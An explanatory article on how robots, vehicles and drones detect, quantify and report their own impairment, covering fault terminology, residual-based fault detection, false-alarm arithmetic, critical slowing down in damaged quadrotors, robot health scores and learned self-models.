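# How autonomous systems detect their own impairment and report it to people

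## Faults, impairment and what it means for a machine to know its condition

Robots, vehicles and AI models lose capability over time. Parts wear, sensors drift, collisions bend parts out of shape, and new software changes how other components behave. Engineers have long built machines that detect some of these losses, and a growing body of research covers machines that also estimate how much a loss limits what they can do and report the result to people. This work draws on reliability engineering, control theory, robotics and the study of language models, which use the same few terms in different senses.

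A delivery robot on city pavements might detect pedestrians with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance from the reflections of its own laser light. When new, the lidar might detect a pedestrian at 40 metres, but after years of wear only at 20. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) lists weakening of the laser diode as an ordinary form of wear that shortens detection range. The remaining data may still look normal, because the lidar gets no echo from a pedestrian beyond its range, just as it gets none from an empty street.

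The robot may detect that its lidar's range has halved without working out that, at its usual speed, it can no longer stop in time for some obstacles. It may also do both without a message reaching anyone who could act. For example, it may log the falling signal strength in a file that nobody opens and keep driving at full speed. It may slow down by exactly the right amount but send no message, so that the company learns about the lidar only when deliveries run late or another part breaks. Or it may send "lidar signal low" to the control room without estimating whether it can still cross a road.

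### Fault, impairment and failure

A fault is a defect in a part, such as a weakened diode, a chipped propeller or a stuck sensor. An impairment is a loss of capability compared with what the same system could do before, or with what its makers specified. A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver what it should. In the grocery robot, the ageing diode is the fault and the loss of 20 metres of reach is the impairment. A failure would be a collision or an undelivered bag.

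Engineering vocabularies usually place "error", rather than "impairment", between fault and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the known or supposed cause of the error. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has the same three steps. For example, a distance reading of 30 metres is an error if the wall is 12 metres away. Impairment concerns what the machine can still do and how reliably, which a dispatcher has to know before sending it out.

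The vocabularies conflict over the word "failure". *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reserves it for a permanent interruption of a required function and calls an intermittent irregularity a malfunction. Avižienis and colleagues count any departure from correct service as a failure, however short, and call the return to correct service restoration. The broader definition is better for machines that operate among people. Under it, a robot that freezes for ten seconds in the middle of a crossing and forces a driver to brake has failed, even though it then drives on.

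Each of the three can occur without the next. If the robot has two lidars with the same view and one fails, there is a fault, but the robot sees as far as before. It no longer has a spare, however, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking a fault in this way can conceal "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". If the makers specified that the robot should survive the loss of a lidar, it is now impaired in that respect only. Possenti and colleagues observe that sensor fusion, in which software merges camera, radar and lidar data into one picture, can similarly mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one it is.

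Tests on real cars show that a list of a car's faults is a poor guide to its impairments. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) deliberately degraded sensors and observed how driver-assistance features behaved. Some features shut down, some performed worse, and some showed no change, depending on how the software processed the weakened signal and how much redundancy it had.

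An impairment need not end in failure either. The short-sighted robot may still deliver every bag on a quiet pavement at noon. When a system loses one of several specified functions and the rest still work, Avižienis and colleagues call the loss a partial failure and say the system is in a degraded mode. The line between impairment and failure therefore depends slightly on how finely one lists the functions.

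A system can also become impaired without any single part breaking. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Machines that know they are aging*, describe an underwater vehicle after two years of inspecting pipelines. Its battery holds a fraction of its original energy and its depth sensors have drifted, but its planning software still uses the figures for a new vehicle. The vehicle's capability gradually falls below what its plans require without triggering conventional diagnostics. They call this "agnostic collapse" and support it with simulations of a marine vehicle, but describe the simulations only in outline, so the paper is better evidence that the pattern can happen than of how often it does.

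A machine can fail even when nothing is wrong with it. A robot that delivers a package to a mistyped address has failed the customer, and repairing the robot would not fix the problem.

### What counts as an impairment

The definition involves a comparison, and disputes about whether a machine is impaired are mostly about what to compare it with.

A worn battery counts as an impairment. If a full charge used to last eight hours and now lasts five, the robot can do less than it once did from the same state. A low battery does not count, because discharge is part of how the robot works. A robot at 15 percent charge cannot finish a route that it could have finished earlier in the day, so it has lost a capability in the everyday sense, but on a full charge it can do as much as before. The operator will want to know about both conditions, though a low battery needs recharging and a worn one needs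 replacing.

Fog is harder to classify. A healthy lidar in fog may reach only 20 metres, as the aged one does in clear air, and a pedestrian at 30 metres is in the same danger. Possenti and colleagues treat hardware, calibration and software defects as faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262. Weather belongs under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system has no defect but performs inadequately. They then use "fault" for both, because both corrupt the sensor's output. For impairment, a more useful test is whether the loss remains when the robot moves elsewhere. A robot regains its range when it drives out of fog, but mud on the lidar's cover continues to limit its range until it is wiped off. Mud therefore counts as an impairment and fog does not, unless the makers specified a range in fog that the robot fails to reach. This test is hard to apply from inside the robot, since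 a robot that measures only its own range gets the same number from fog and from mud.

A wheeled robot that never could climb stairs is limited but not impaired, because it has lost no ability. If the maker sold it as a stair-climber, however, it falls short of its specification and is impaired from the day it leaves the factory. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "downgrading" for cases where the developer delivers a system with less functionality or lower performance than the original specification required.

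Language models also raise the question of what counts as impairment. Developers often compress a model before release by storing its numerical parameters at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run but may make it less accurate. Compression affects some layers more than others, and Chin and colleagues cite a method, HAWQ-V2, that keeps higher precision in the most sensitive layers. If the developer tested the compressed version and published those results, the released model does not count as impaired, because it meets every baseline that anyone outside the company has. The uncompressed original might perform better, but it is a different system, and no user ever depended on it.

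Two changes to the example reverse the answer. If the maker publishes the parent's test scores but ships the compressed version, that is downgrading. If the maker compresses the model some months after release and keeps the name, that is impairment in the plainest sense, because customers then have a system that does less than it did before. This reading treats whatever people reach under the same name as the same system. One could object that new parameters make a new system, and for an engineer tracing a cause, they do. But the people who depend on the system care about something closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call service, the system's behaviour as its users perceive it.

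Many models work through a problem at length before they reply, and whoever runs a model can cap that work without changing its parameters. If the user picks a quick setting, the model is not impaired, because the user can switch back to full capability. If the provider lowers the cap at busy hours and users cannot override it, the model is intact but the service is impaired. A cut in computing time counts as impairment when it is outside the user's control and takes the service below what it used to deliver or what the provider specified.

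A machine might also reduce its own computing on purpose. Chin and colleagues propose that ageing machines switch to lighter models and plan less far ahead as their hardware declines. This response to one impairment introduces another, ideally a smaller one.

### The people concerned, and two kinds of wrong alarm

The operator is the person responsible for running the system, such as the dispatcher who can call the grocery robot back. The user is the person it serves, in this case the customer waiting for the groceries. A bystander is anyone else it affects, such as a pedestrian who never agreed to share the pavement with it. One person can hold two of these roles; the driver of a car with automatic braking is both operator and user.

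Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish users, who receive the service, from administrators, who have the authority to manage, modify and repair the system. They also list providers, infrastructure and intruders as parts of a system's surroundings, but they have no separate category for pedestrians. Only their definition of safety covers pedestrians, as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

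A fault check can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm when nothing is broken. Making a given check more sensitive usually reduces missed faults but increases false alarms. When faults are rare, even a check that is good by most standards can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company checks 1,000 robots every morning and two of them have a weakened lidar. A check that catches 95 percent of weak lidars and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy ones will produce, on average, about two true alarms and ten false ones each morning. The dispatcher will find nothing wrong with about five out of every six robots she pulls off the street.

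### Monitoring, self-assessment and self-awareness

Monitoring means that a signal about the machine's condition exists somewhere in the system. SICK's *Maximize sensor availability with picoScan100 contamination indication*, the manufacturer's own product description, presents a lidar that checks its cover for dirt and reports it as clean, minor contamination or heavy contamination. This helps whoever cleans the sensor, but it doesn't give the robot a stopping distance, and the robot can receive the signal without acting on it.

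Self-assessment begins when the system uses such signals to estimate how likely it is to complete a given task. The robot's planner would have to translate "heavy contamination" into a visible range of 20 metres, and that range into the chance of crossing a particular road safely. To do this, the machine needs some internal representation of its own abilities. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) sets out this requirement for automated vehicles, which should adapt their planned actions to their current control capabilities while they drive. The planner also needs to receive measurements in a form it can use. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) treats this as partly an organisational problem and offers a process for the parties involved in building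 a vehicle to agree on the interfaces.

According to Chin and colleagues, most existing work sends health signals to engineers or uses them to adjust local settings, but does not use them to change the machine's plans. They propose giving power, sensing, memory and computation each a health value, from one (fully healthy) to zero (failed), and using those values to help determine what the machine attempts. They argue that a machine that cannot reason about its own condition may keep attempting what its hardware can no longer do, or may enter a safe mode long before it has to and waste the capability it still has. They also want explicit, auditable criteria for changes of mode, since a machine that revises its own plans may make choices that its designers never authorised.

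Self-awareness in the functional sense is broader than any single estimate. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) defines it as the degree to which an automated vehicle can accurately assess its state, capabilities and limitations, and treats self-monitoring as one component. Because this definition requires accuracy, a robot that estimates its probability of success before every trip but is nearly always wrong has very little self-awareness.

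Terminology varies a good deal. *Can I do it* (2024) finds that research on robots that assess and manage themselves goes by the names self-awareness, self-confidence, self-adaptation and meta-control. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey, describes autonomous vehicles as having high situational awareness but no self-awareness.

None of these abilities implies feeling. A contamination level is an output value, and a self-assessment is an estimate that can be right or wrong. A machine could do all of this very well without feeling anything when it is damaged, and a good score for functional self-awareness is no evidence of pain or worry.

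### From built-in tests to learned monitoring

Fault detection came first. SAPO, a computer that Antonín Svoboda built in Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, ran redundant units and settled disagreements between them by vote, and its faulty memory drums made a noise before they failed. Aircraft makers later installed built-in test equipment, which detects a fault and announces or logs it for the maintenance crew. The system may also work around the fault in the meantime. By the 1970s, a computer aboard the F-14 fighter had both a built-in self-test and redundancy. Such a test shows whether a unit responds as it should, but the crew must judge what the aircraft can still do without that unit.

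Engineers then began to compare a machine's measurements with predictions from a mathematical model of the machine, and to treat the difference, called the residual, as a sign of a fault. By 1997 this approach was mature enough for Isermann and Ballé to publish the definitions that IFAC still lists. More recent methods learn from data what normal operation or particular faults look like. IFAC (2026) lists methods based on machine learning, deep learning and large language models among the topics for its 2027 conference on fault detection, alongside linear models and statistical filters. The list reflects the submissions the organisers expect and is not evidence that the methods work.

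*Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025) describes vehicles that may eventually track their battery, engine and sensor health, along with their own confidence, and change their behaviour before a constraint takes effect.

A more immediate problem for learned monitoring is its training data. Possenti and colleagues report that most diagnostic models for vehicle sensors train on datasets heavily biased towards bad weather, with real hardware and logical faults underrepresented. A monitor trained on such data may recognise fog very well but have had hardly any examples of an ageing laser diode to learn from.

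## How a machine detects that something is wrong

A monitor can detect a fault it has no examples of if it has a good description of healthy operation. That description can be a set of equations, a model fitted to recordings of a healthy machine, or a simple rule such as "this sensor sends a pulse every two minutes". The monitor raises an alarm when the machine's behavior departs far enough from the description. Control engineers call this step fault detection, and they call the next step, finding the part responsible, fault isolation.

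### Prediction, measurement and residual

Suppose the delivery robot's software sends a current to the drive motors. A model of the motors and wheels predicts that this current will move the robot at 1.20 metres per second, and a sensor on the wheel measures 1.17. The software subtracts the measurement from the prediction and gets a residual of 0.03 metres per second. It repeats the comparison ten times a second.

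A healthy robot's residual is rarely exactly zero, because pavements are uneven and sensors are noisy. An engineer therefore records it over many healthy trips. Suppose it follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second. She sets a threshold of three standard deviations, or 0.15 metres per second, in either direction, and counts any residual beyond it as an exceedance. If a dragging brake slows the robot by 0.20 metres per second, the residuals scatter around 0.20, four standard deviations from zero, and most of them exceed the threshold.

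A check for a dragging brake should predict the robot's speed from its motor current rather than from the speed its planner requested. The speed controller raises the current whenever the wheels turn too slowly, so a robot with a dragging brake soon returns to the requested speed, and comparing measured speed with requested speed would find nothing. Predicting speed from the current would still reveal the fault, because the robot now needs more current than it should to hold that speed. This check would also flag a healthy robot carrying an extra twenty kilos, so either the model has to include the load or the threshold has to allow for it.

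Some residuals can be calculated with hardly any model. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) compares two estimates of a robot's position, one based on wheel rotation and the other on several sensors combined. When the robot is stuck and its wheels spin, the first estimate keeps changing while the second stays roughly the same, so the gap between them grows.

### How often a healthy robot triggers the alarm

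A Gaussian residual falls more than three standard deviations from its mean with a probability of 0.0027, or about once in 370 samples. At ten independent samples a second, a detector that raises an alarm every time this happens gives a false alarm about every 37 seconds, which is too often for people to work with.

The usual remedy is to raise the alarm only after several samples in a row exceed the threshold. If each sample exceeds it with probability *p*, the average wait for three in a row is 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ samples. For the healthy robot, this is about 51 million samples, or 59 days. With the dragging brake, *p* rises to 0.84 and the average wait falls to 4.3 samples, or 0.43 seconds. The stricter rule delays the alarm by about a third of a second and makes false alarms more than 100,000 times rarer.

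Small faults are different. The table shows the average wait for an alarm under each rule, by how far the fault shifts the mean residual.

| Shift in the mean | One exceedance | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 37 seconds | 59 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 4.4 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
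| 4 standard deviations | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A brake that drags only slightly could go unnoticed for hours, but averaging makes it easier to detect. The mean of 25 successive residuals has a fifth of the scatter of a single residual, so a shift of one standard deviation in the residuals is a shift of five standard deviations in their mean, and 2.5 seconds of data are enough to reveal the fault. Many monitors run a fast check for large faults alongside a slow one for small faults.

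The figure of 59 days between false alarms is also for one residual on one robot. A company running 1,000 such robots around the clock would get about 17 false alarms a day.

### When the samples are not independent

In the formula, each exceedance is independent of the others, which is why three in a row are so rare. But real disturbances persist across samples. If the robot spends two seconds on a steep ramp that its model leaves out, the ramp pushes 20 successive samples in the same direction, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

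Engineers measure this persistence with the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a signal and the same signal one sample earlier. It is zero when successive samples are unrelated and close to one when each sample nearly repeats the last. If each value of a residual is half the previous value plus fresh noise, the autocorrelation is 0.5. The share of samples beyond the threshold is still 0.27 percent, but those samples tend to cluster. After one exceedance, the chance that the next sample also exceeds the threshold rises from 0.27 percent to about 6 percent. The average time between false alarms drops from 59 days to less than three hours.

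An autocorrelation of 0.5 is plausible. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) worked with rotor-speed signals from an undamaged drone that had roughly this autocorrelation, although they chose their processing settings to produce it.

The Gaussian assumption is just as fragile. If occasional large errors push one percent of healthy samples over the threshold instead of 0.27 percent, three consecutive samples will exceed it about every 28 hours, even if the samples are independent.

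An engineer can space the samples further apart, which slows detection, or extend the model until the residual is unpredictable. She can also count false alarms in recordings of healthy robots instead of relying on the theory. This is the most trustworthy method, but confirming a rate of one false alarm in 59 days takes many months of recording in which she is sure that nothing was broken.

Another approach uses limits instead of probabilities. The engineer specifies the worst noise and the widest range of loads she expects, and the software raises an alarm only if no healthy robot within those limits could have produced the measurement. If the limits are right, the software never raises a false alarm, but it misses any fault whose measurements a healthy robot could also have produced.

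### Finding the faulty part

One large residual shows that two numbers disagree, but not which of them is wrong. To identify the wrong one, the software needs several residuals that depend on different parts. For example, a robot might estimate its speed separately from its wheels, lidar and satellite navigation, and its software could compare each pair of estimates.

| Faulty part | Wheels against lidar | Wheels against satellite | Lidar against satellite |
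|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor | large | large | normal |
| Lidar | large | normal | large |
| Satellite receiver | normal | large | large |

Each fault produces its own pattern of residuals, which the software looks up to identify the fault. Two speed estimates would give only one residual, which could reveal a fault but not locate it. Two simultaneous faults can make all three residuals large, and then the pattern does not show which two parts are faulty.

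Different causes can also produce the same pattern. If the wheels spin on wet leaves, the wheel estimate disagrees with the other two, just as it would if the wheel sensor were broken. A second measurement of the wheel's rotation, taken from the motor's electrical signals, would distinguish the two cases because it would agree with the wheel sensor only if the sensor were working.

A correct diagnosis may not identify the underlying cause. A worn bearing often results from a misaligned shaft, and a mechanic who replaces only the bearing will soon have to replace it again.

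### A robot skin that reports by pulse

Calculating residuals requires measurements, and a broken sensor may stop sending them. This is easy to miss with sensors that transmit only when something happens. For example, a touch sensor that sends data only under pressure will send nothing if its wire has been cut, just as it does when nothing is touching it.

A robot skin from late 2025 avoids this by making its sensors transmit all the time. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced the work, which the team published in the journal PNAS. "Neuromorphic" means the electronics imitate nerves, in this case by sending trains of short pulses instead of a continuous reading. According to the news site TechSpot, pulse frequency mainly encodes pressure, and other features of the pulses identify the sensor they come from. Each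 sensor also sends a periodic pulse to confirm that it is working. If the pulses stop, the network marks that patch of skin as damaged or disconnected. The skin consists of replaceable modules, so someone can swap the damaged one.

The news site The Debrief reports that these pulses come 75 to 150 seconds apart. If that is right, a cut could go unnoticed for up to two and a half minutes. That is fast enough for a technician who replaces skin modules, but too slow to stop an arm that is already crushing something.

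Choosing how many missed pulses should trigger an alarm involves the same trade-off as choosing how many exceedances should. Suppose a sensor sends a pulse every 100 seconds and one pulse in a hundred is lost, independently of the others. An alarm at the first missed pulse would produce a false alarm about every three hours per sensor. Waiting for three missed pulses in a row would reduce that to about one every three years, but a real cut would take about five minutes to detect.

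The pulse shows only that the sensor can still transmit. A worn sensor that registers half the real pressure could keep pulsing on schedule and count as healthy. This matters for a skin with such fine resolution. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a thesis from the same university, gives the figure as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. To detect a loss of sensitivity, the robot would have to press on something with a known force and compare the reading with the prediction, which is another use of a residual. A missing pulse also doesn't show whether the cause is a cut or a loose connector.

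The team also describes "active pain detection", which is a separate function. When pressure passes a set threshold, the skin triggers a reflex without waiting for the central processor, and in tests a robotic arm recoiled. This signal comes before the damage and may prevent it, while the missing pulse comes after. (A connected robotic face also changed its expression, but that is a display for people and plays no part in detection.)

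### Slow recovery as an early warning

All of these methods check for something specific, such as a wrong speed or a missing pulse, but a machine can become dangerous even when every part passes its own test. In a simulated example from van Beers and colleagues, a controller can handle either a slightly slow motor or a sensor that resonates at one frequency, but becomes unstable when it has both. They also cite the crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 in January 2021. By their reading of the accident report, the crash was caused by a buildup of faults in the aircraft and by control systems that overcompensated and reacted late, rather than by any single component.

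Controllers make an impairment hard to spot because they compensate for it to keep the machine on course. The operator sees normal performance until a small disturbance, such as a gust, is more than the controller can correct.

Ecologists and climate scientists have studied the same problem in lakes, forests and ocean currents by looking at how fast the system recovers from small disturbances. Recovery slows as a system nears the point of instability, an effect called critical slowing down. A ball nudged from the bottom of a steep bowl rolls back quickly, for example, but if the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return to the same place.

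The lag-1 autocorrelation picks this up without anyone having to nudge the system, since noise does so all the time. In the simplest case, the deviation from normal follows the rule

next deviation = *a* × current deviation + noise,

and *a* is the lag-1 autocorrelation. If *a* is 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one sample and a thousandth after ten. If *a* is 0.9, about a third of it is still there after ten samples. At 1, disturbances no longer die away and the system has lost its stability. In the language of control theory, *a* equals e^(λΔt), where Δt is the time between samples and λ is the rate of recovery, a negative number that climbs to zero as instability approaches.

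Persistence, the similarity between successive samples, makes the threshold calculation unreliable, but it can also be measured as a sign that the system is recovering more slowly. This evidence is indirect, because a vibration that shifts to a lower frequency also makes successive samples more alike, even if the system recovers as quickly as before.

### Quadrotors with clipped propellers

van Beers and colleagues tested the idea on real aircraft, and PNAS published the work in 2026. They took a drone with four rotors, weighing about half a kilo, and clipped the blade tips of one propeller at a time. Cameras around an indoor arena tracked the drone while it flew by itself. It hovered, flew circles with a radius of three metres, and moved between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan.

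With 30 percent of the blade damaged, the drone could not fly stably. Its rotor speeds swung rapidly and it shot upwards out of control, which drone pilots call a flyaway. At 15 percent it usually flew well, but flyaways occasionally occurred in demanding conditions. The team therefore kept damage below 30 percent when collecting data, recording 50 flights without damage, 105 at 10 percent damage and 92 at 15 percent. All 247 flights lasted about a minute and ended without a crash.

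At 10 percent damage, the drone followed its course almost as closely as it did with intact propellers, but the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds was higher. The increase was statistically significant at both 10 and 15 percent damage, and larger at 15 percent. The team removed slow trends and computed the autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds. Because overlapping windows share data and are not independent, they used one median per rotor in each flight.

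A statistically significant rise can still be an unreliable alarm. A fleet manager could see the trend over many flights, but would often be wrong about a single reading. A random median from the flights at 10 percent damage is higher than one from the undamaged flights 59 percent of the time, against 50 percent if damage made no difference. At 15 percent damage, it is higher 76 percent of the time. The typical increase was about 0.006 at 10 percent damage and 0.027 at 15 percent, on a healthy value of around 0.5. When the team clipped only a front propeller by 10 percent, the rise was not significant.

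The experiment makes the signal look weaker than it is, because the averages include the three intact rotors, which changed little, and the data at 15 percent come only from flights that the drone survived. However, the analysis counts the four rotors of one flight as four independent data points, although they share the same battery, wind and controller, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than published.

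Damage to the rear rotors raised the autocorrelation more than damage to the front ones. The team thinks the likely cause is the battery, which sits towards the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. Damage on the left had a slightly larger effect than damage on the right, and the rear left motor ran 5°C warmer than the others. The method detected these differences even though nobody had built them into a model of the drone.

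A second drone with similar parts but different flight software, Betaflight, could still hover with 55 percent of a blade damaged. The first drone's software relies on accelerometers, which pick up the vibration of a damaged propeller and cause the software to overcorrect. Betaflight relies on them less, but it cannot fly the drone autonomously, so a human piloted it. The comparison is imperfect because the second drone was also more than 40 percent lighter and only had to hover. But the first drone could not even hover under manual control at 30 percent damage, so the easier task does not explain the difference. The 30 percent threshold is therefore specific to that drone and its software, and a software update could change it.

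van Beers and colleagues are frank about the limits. The autocorrelation does not show how far away the point of instability is, or what is causing the approach to it. It also needs a healthy baseline. A drone that leaves the factory close to instability may lose control before the signal has had room to rise. And the team calculated everything after the flights, so no drone in the experiment acted on a warning.

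### A forecast of less than a second

A July 2026 follow-up, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), adapted the method to forecast loss of control. It analysed 91 losses of control on four drones, none of which had clipped propellers or any other known fault. Pilots provoked 83 of the losses by spinning the drone at up to 2,000 degrees a second, which, together with the delay of the motors, sets off growing oscillations. The other eight were flyaways.

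The forecaster compares recent autocorrelation values, over several windows at once, with two reference distributions, one for normal flight and one for loss of control. A short window fills up with alarming values before a long one does, and the forecaster uses the difference in their lengths to estimate the time left before loss of control. For example, if a 300-sample window triggers a detection and the full alarm needs 750 samples, loss of control should follow 450 samples later, or 0.9 seconds at 500 samples a second. The forecaster also uses a medium window to check whether the trend is speeding up, and shortens the estimate if it is.

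The method gave at most 0.9 seconds of warning, and an average of 0.44 seconds on the smallest drone. On another drone, it detected all 34 losses of control before they happened and correctly passed 82 percent of the normal flights. Because the autocorrelation should in theory approach one, the team could replace the recorded data on loss of control with an assumed range of 0.9 to 1.0. The results barely changed, so a detector can be trained without crashing drones. With these assumed values and most of its settings unchanged, the method also caught all eight flyaways on the two remaining drones.

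The false alarms are harder to judge, because the data contain far more losses of control than normal flights. One drone had only one normal flight, and the forecaster raised alarms during it. The team notes that the rotor speeds were oscillating worryingly at those moments, so the alarms may have been reasonable warnings of a flyaway that didn't happen.

van Beers and colleagues consider 0.44 seconds enough for a flight controller to correct course, but they did not test a recovery. It is hardly enough for a person. A pilot who got the warning half a second ahead would still be working out what it meant when the drone turned over. The slower rise in the clipped-propeller flights is more useful to people, because it can show up several flights before anything goes wrong and leaves time for an inspection.

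### One health score for the whole robot

By this point the robot might have dozens of residuals, pulses and autocorrelations, and an operator with ten robots to watch cannot follow them all. Ramesh and colleagues took their solution from hospitals, where nurses combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into one score that ranks patients by urgency. They propose five "robot vitals" for a wheeled robot:

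- whether it is getting closer to its goal
- how strongly it jolts on rough ground
- whether the gap between its two position estimates keeps changing
- whether it has stopped or is going too fast
- how noisy its laser scanner is

A formula converts each vital into a probability that the robot is "suffering", which here means only that it is performing badly. For the position gap, the probability rises by 0.2 for every second that the gap keeps changing and reaches 1 after five seconds. The constants come from preliminary tests and must be adjusted for each type of robot. The software then combines the five probabilities with equal weight into *P* and adds up *P* × log *P* over time to get the robot's health score, where zero is best and lower numbers are worse.

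In simulation, the team sent a robot across flat and uneven ground, with and without artificial noise in its laser scanner, 15 times in each of ten conditions. Average health was lower on trips that took longer, with a rank correlation of −0.93. On a real robot, with a high-friction mat in place of uneven ground, the correlation was −0.77 over 42 trials. The robot failed to finish five of these trials, and its health fell below −1.4 when it got stuck.

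These correlations are less impressive than they look. Two of the five vitals measure whether the robot is moving and approaching its goal, and a robot that does neither will take longer to arrive. The score also fell when the robot slowed down just to plan a route around obstacles. Apart from the artificial laser noise, the trials made the surroundings harder and left the robot intact, so they show little about whether the score can reveal an impairment.

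In the printed formula, *P* × log *P* is zero when *P* is 0, falls to its lowest value when *P* is about 0.37, and returns to zero when *P* is 1. A robot that is certain to be in trouble would therefore get the same perfect score as one that is certainly fine. Since health tracked performance in the experiments, either *P* stayed mostly in the lower range or the team's software differs from the formula in the paper.

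The main problem with a single score is that robots in very different condition can share it, and repairing the formula would not solve this. Suppose *P* is the average of the five vitals. If the laser scanner is useless and everything else is perfect, the average is 0.2. If all five vitals are slightly off, at 0.2 each, the average is also 0.2. The second robot can probably finish its round, while the first may no longer detect pedestrians. Adding vitals makes this worse, because with ten, the useless scanner would raise the average by only 0.1.

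The average also hides a missing vital. The real robot had no sensor for jolts, so the team calculated its health score from the other four vitals, and they consider it a strength that the score still worked. But an operator who sees only the score cannot tell whether the robot is detecting no jolts or has stopped measuring them. The operator's screen would need one more line to show the worst vital next to the average and list any that are missing.

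## Self-models and the claim of self-awareness

An engineer wrote the delivery robot's model of its motors and wheels before the first trip. As those parts wear, the residual (the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings) grows, but the planner still has no model of the worn robot.

A self-model is a system's internal representation of its own body or workings, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. The engineer's model is a self-model that never changes, but since 2006 researchers have built robots that learn the model from their own movements and can relearn it when the body changes. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) argues that accurate design drawings may not exist for a robot after wear, damage and repair, and that this will matter more as robots work with less maintenance. Even an undamaged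 robot can differ from its drawings. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026), a learned model predicted the position of the tip of a real six-jointed arm with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated version of the nominal model.

### The starfish robot of 2006

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, built a four-legged robot shaped like a starfish, with eight motorised joints. Its software had the laws of physics and eight limb segments to work with, but no information about how the segments fitted together. They could form a single chain, a branching tree or anything between. The only evidence the software used to find out was how far the robot's main body tilted when the joints moved. It worked in five steps:

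1. The robot makes a random movement and records the tilt.
2. The software builds 15 candidate bodies, each a small physics simulation, and varies them until their simulated tilt comes close to the measured one.
3. It searches for a movement on which the candidates disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement. The software revises the candidates in light of the result, drops the ones that predicted badly, and returns to step 3.
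5. After 16 movements, the software takes the best candidate, tries out ways of walking in simulation, and sends the best gait to the real legs.

The third step chooses a movement for which the candidate models predict different results. Suppose one model has a long front leg and another has a short one. If both predict a tilt of 5 degrees when the back legs push, that movement won't help the robot choose between them. But if the long-leg model predicts 12 degrees when the front leg pushes and the short-leg model predicts 4, a measured tilt of 5 is strong evidence against the long leg. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes the procedure as two loops, one that selects actions and one that selects models.

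The method needs few real movements, which are slow and can be risky, but about 260,000 simulated ones per run. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019) identifies the simulations as the method's main drawback, because a damaged robot cannot always stay still while it computes.

In 30 runs on the undamaged robot, the procedure found the right arrangement of limbs 13 times, compared with 7 and 8 times for two versions that moved at random. Chance could explain that gap, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap in average model error, which was 7.3 centimetres with chosen movements and 9.6 and 9.7 with random ones. Still, most runs ended with the wrong arrangement of limbs, and a robot with no other information about its shape cannot check the result. The software can use disagreement among the candidate models as a clue, because the final model tended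 to be less accurate when they disagreed more, though the rank correlation was only 0.43. The team picked the run with the closest agreement and used its model for walking. The resulting gaits moved the real robot forward consistently, though not exactly as far as the simulation predicted.

Then the lower part of one leg came off, leaving 9.7 centimetres. Starting from the chosen model, the software estimated the remaining length with an average error of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres with random movements. The robot worked out a new gait and moved forward again.

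In this experiment the software identified the damage as well as adapting to it. The revised model contains a short leg, and anyone who displays the simulated body can see which leg it is. But the team allowed the software to change only the lengths of the limbs after the damage, not their arrangement. It could therefore describe a fault only as a longer or shorter limb, and could not have represented a leg that had bent sideways.

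### The Columbia robots

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group replaced the physics simulations with neural networks, which need less prior knowledge but are harder to inspect. The 2006 team had chosen explicit simulations partly because a person can check them by eye.

The group's 2019 robot was an off-the-shelf arm with four joints. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reports that the arm made about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, its self-model matched the arm to within about four centimetres. When the arm could correct its position between steps, it picked up objects and dropped them into a container every time. When it carried out the whole plan from the self-model without feedback, it succeeded 44 percent of the time.

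To simulate damage, the researchers swapped a standard part for a 3D-printed one that was longer and set the gripper at a different angle. Lipson said in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *Curious About Consciousness?*, that the hand should have come within four centimetres of its target but was suddenly 16 away. That single error measurement was not enough to identify which part of the arm had changed. Relearning took about a tenth as long as the original period of random movement, and the arm returned to its tasks with little loss of performance.

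Chen and colleagues went further in the next study, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022. They surrounded a robot arm with five depth cameras and trained a network on 7,888 poses. Given a set of joint angles and a point in space, the network estimates the distance from the point to the arm's surface. A planner can use this estimate to check whether the elbow would hit a shelf. The network was accurate to about one percent of the arm's workspace. In a simulated test with an obstacle, the planner classified 95 of 100 routes as collision-free, and 92 of them were.

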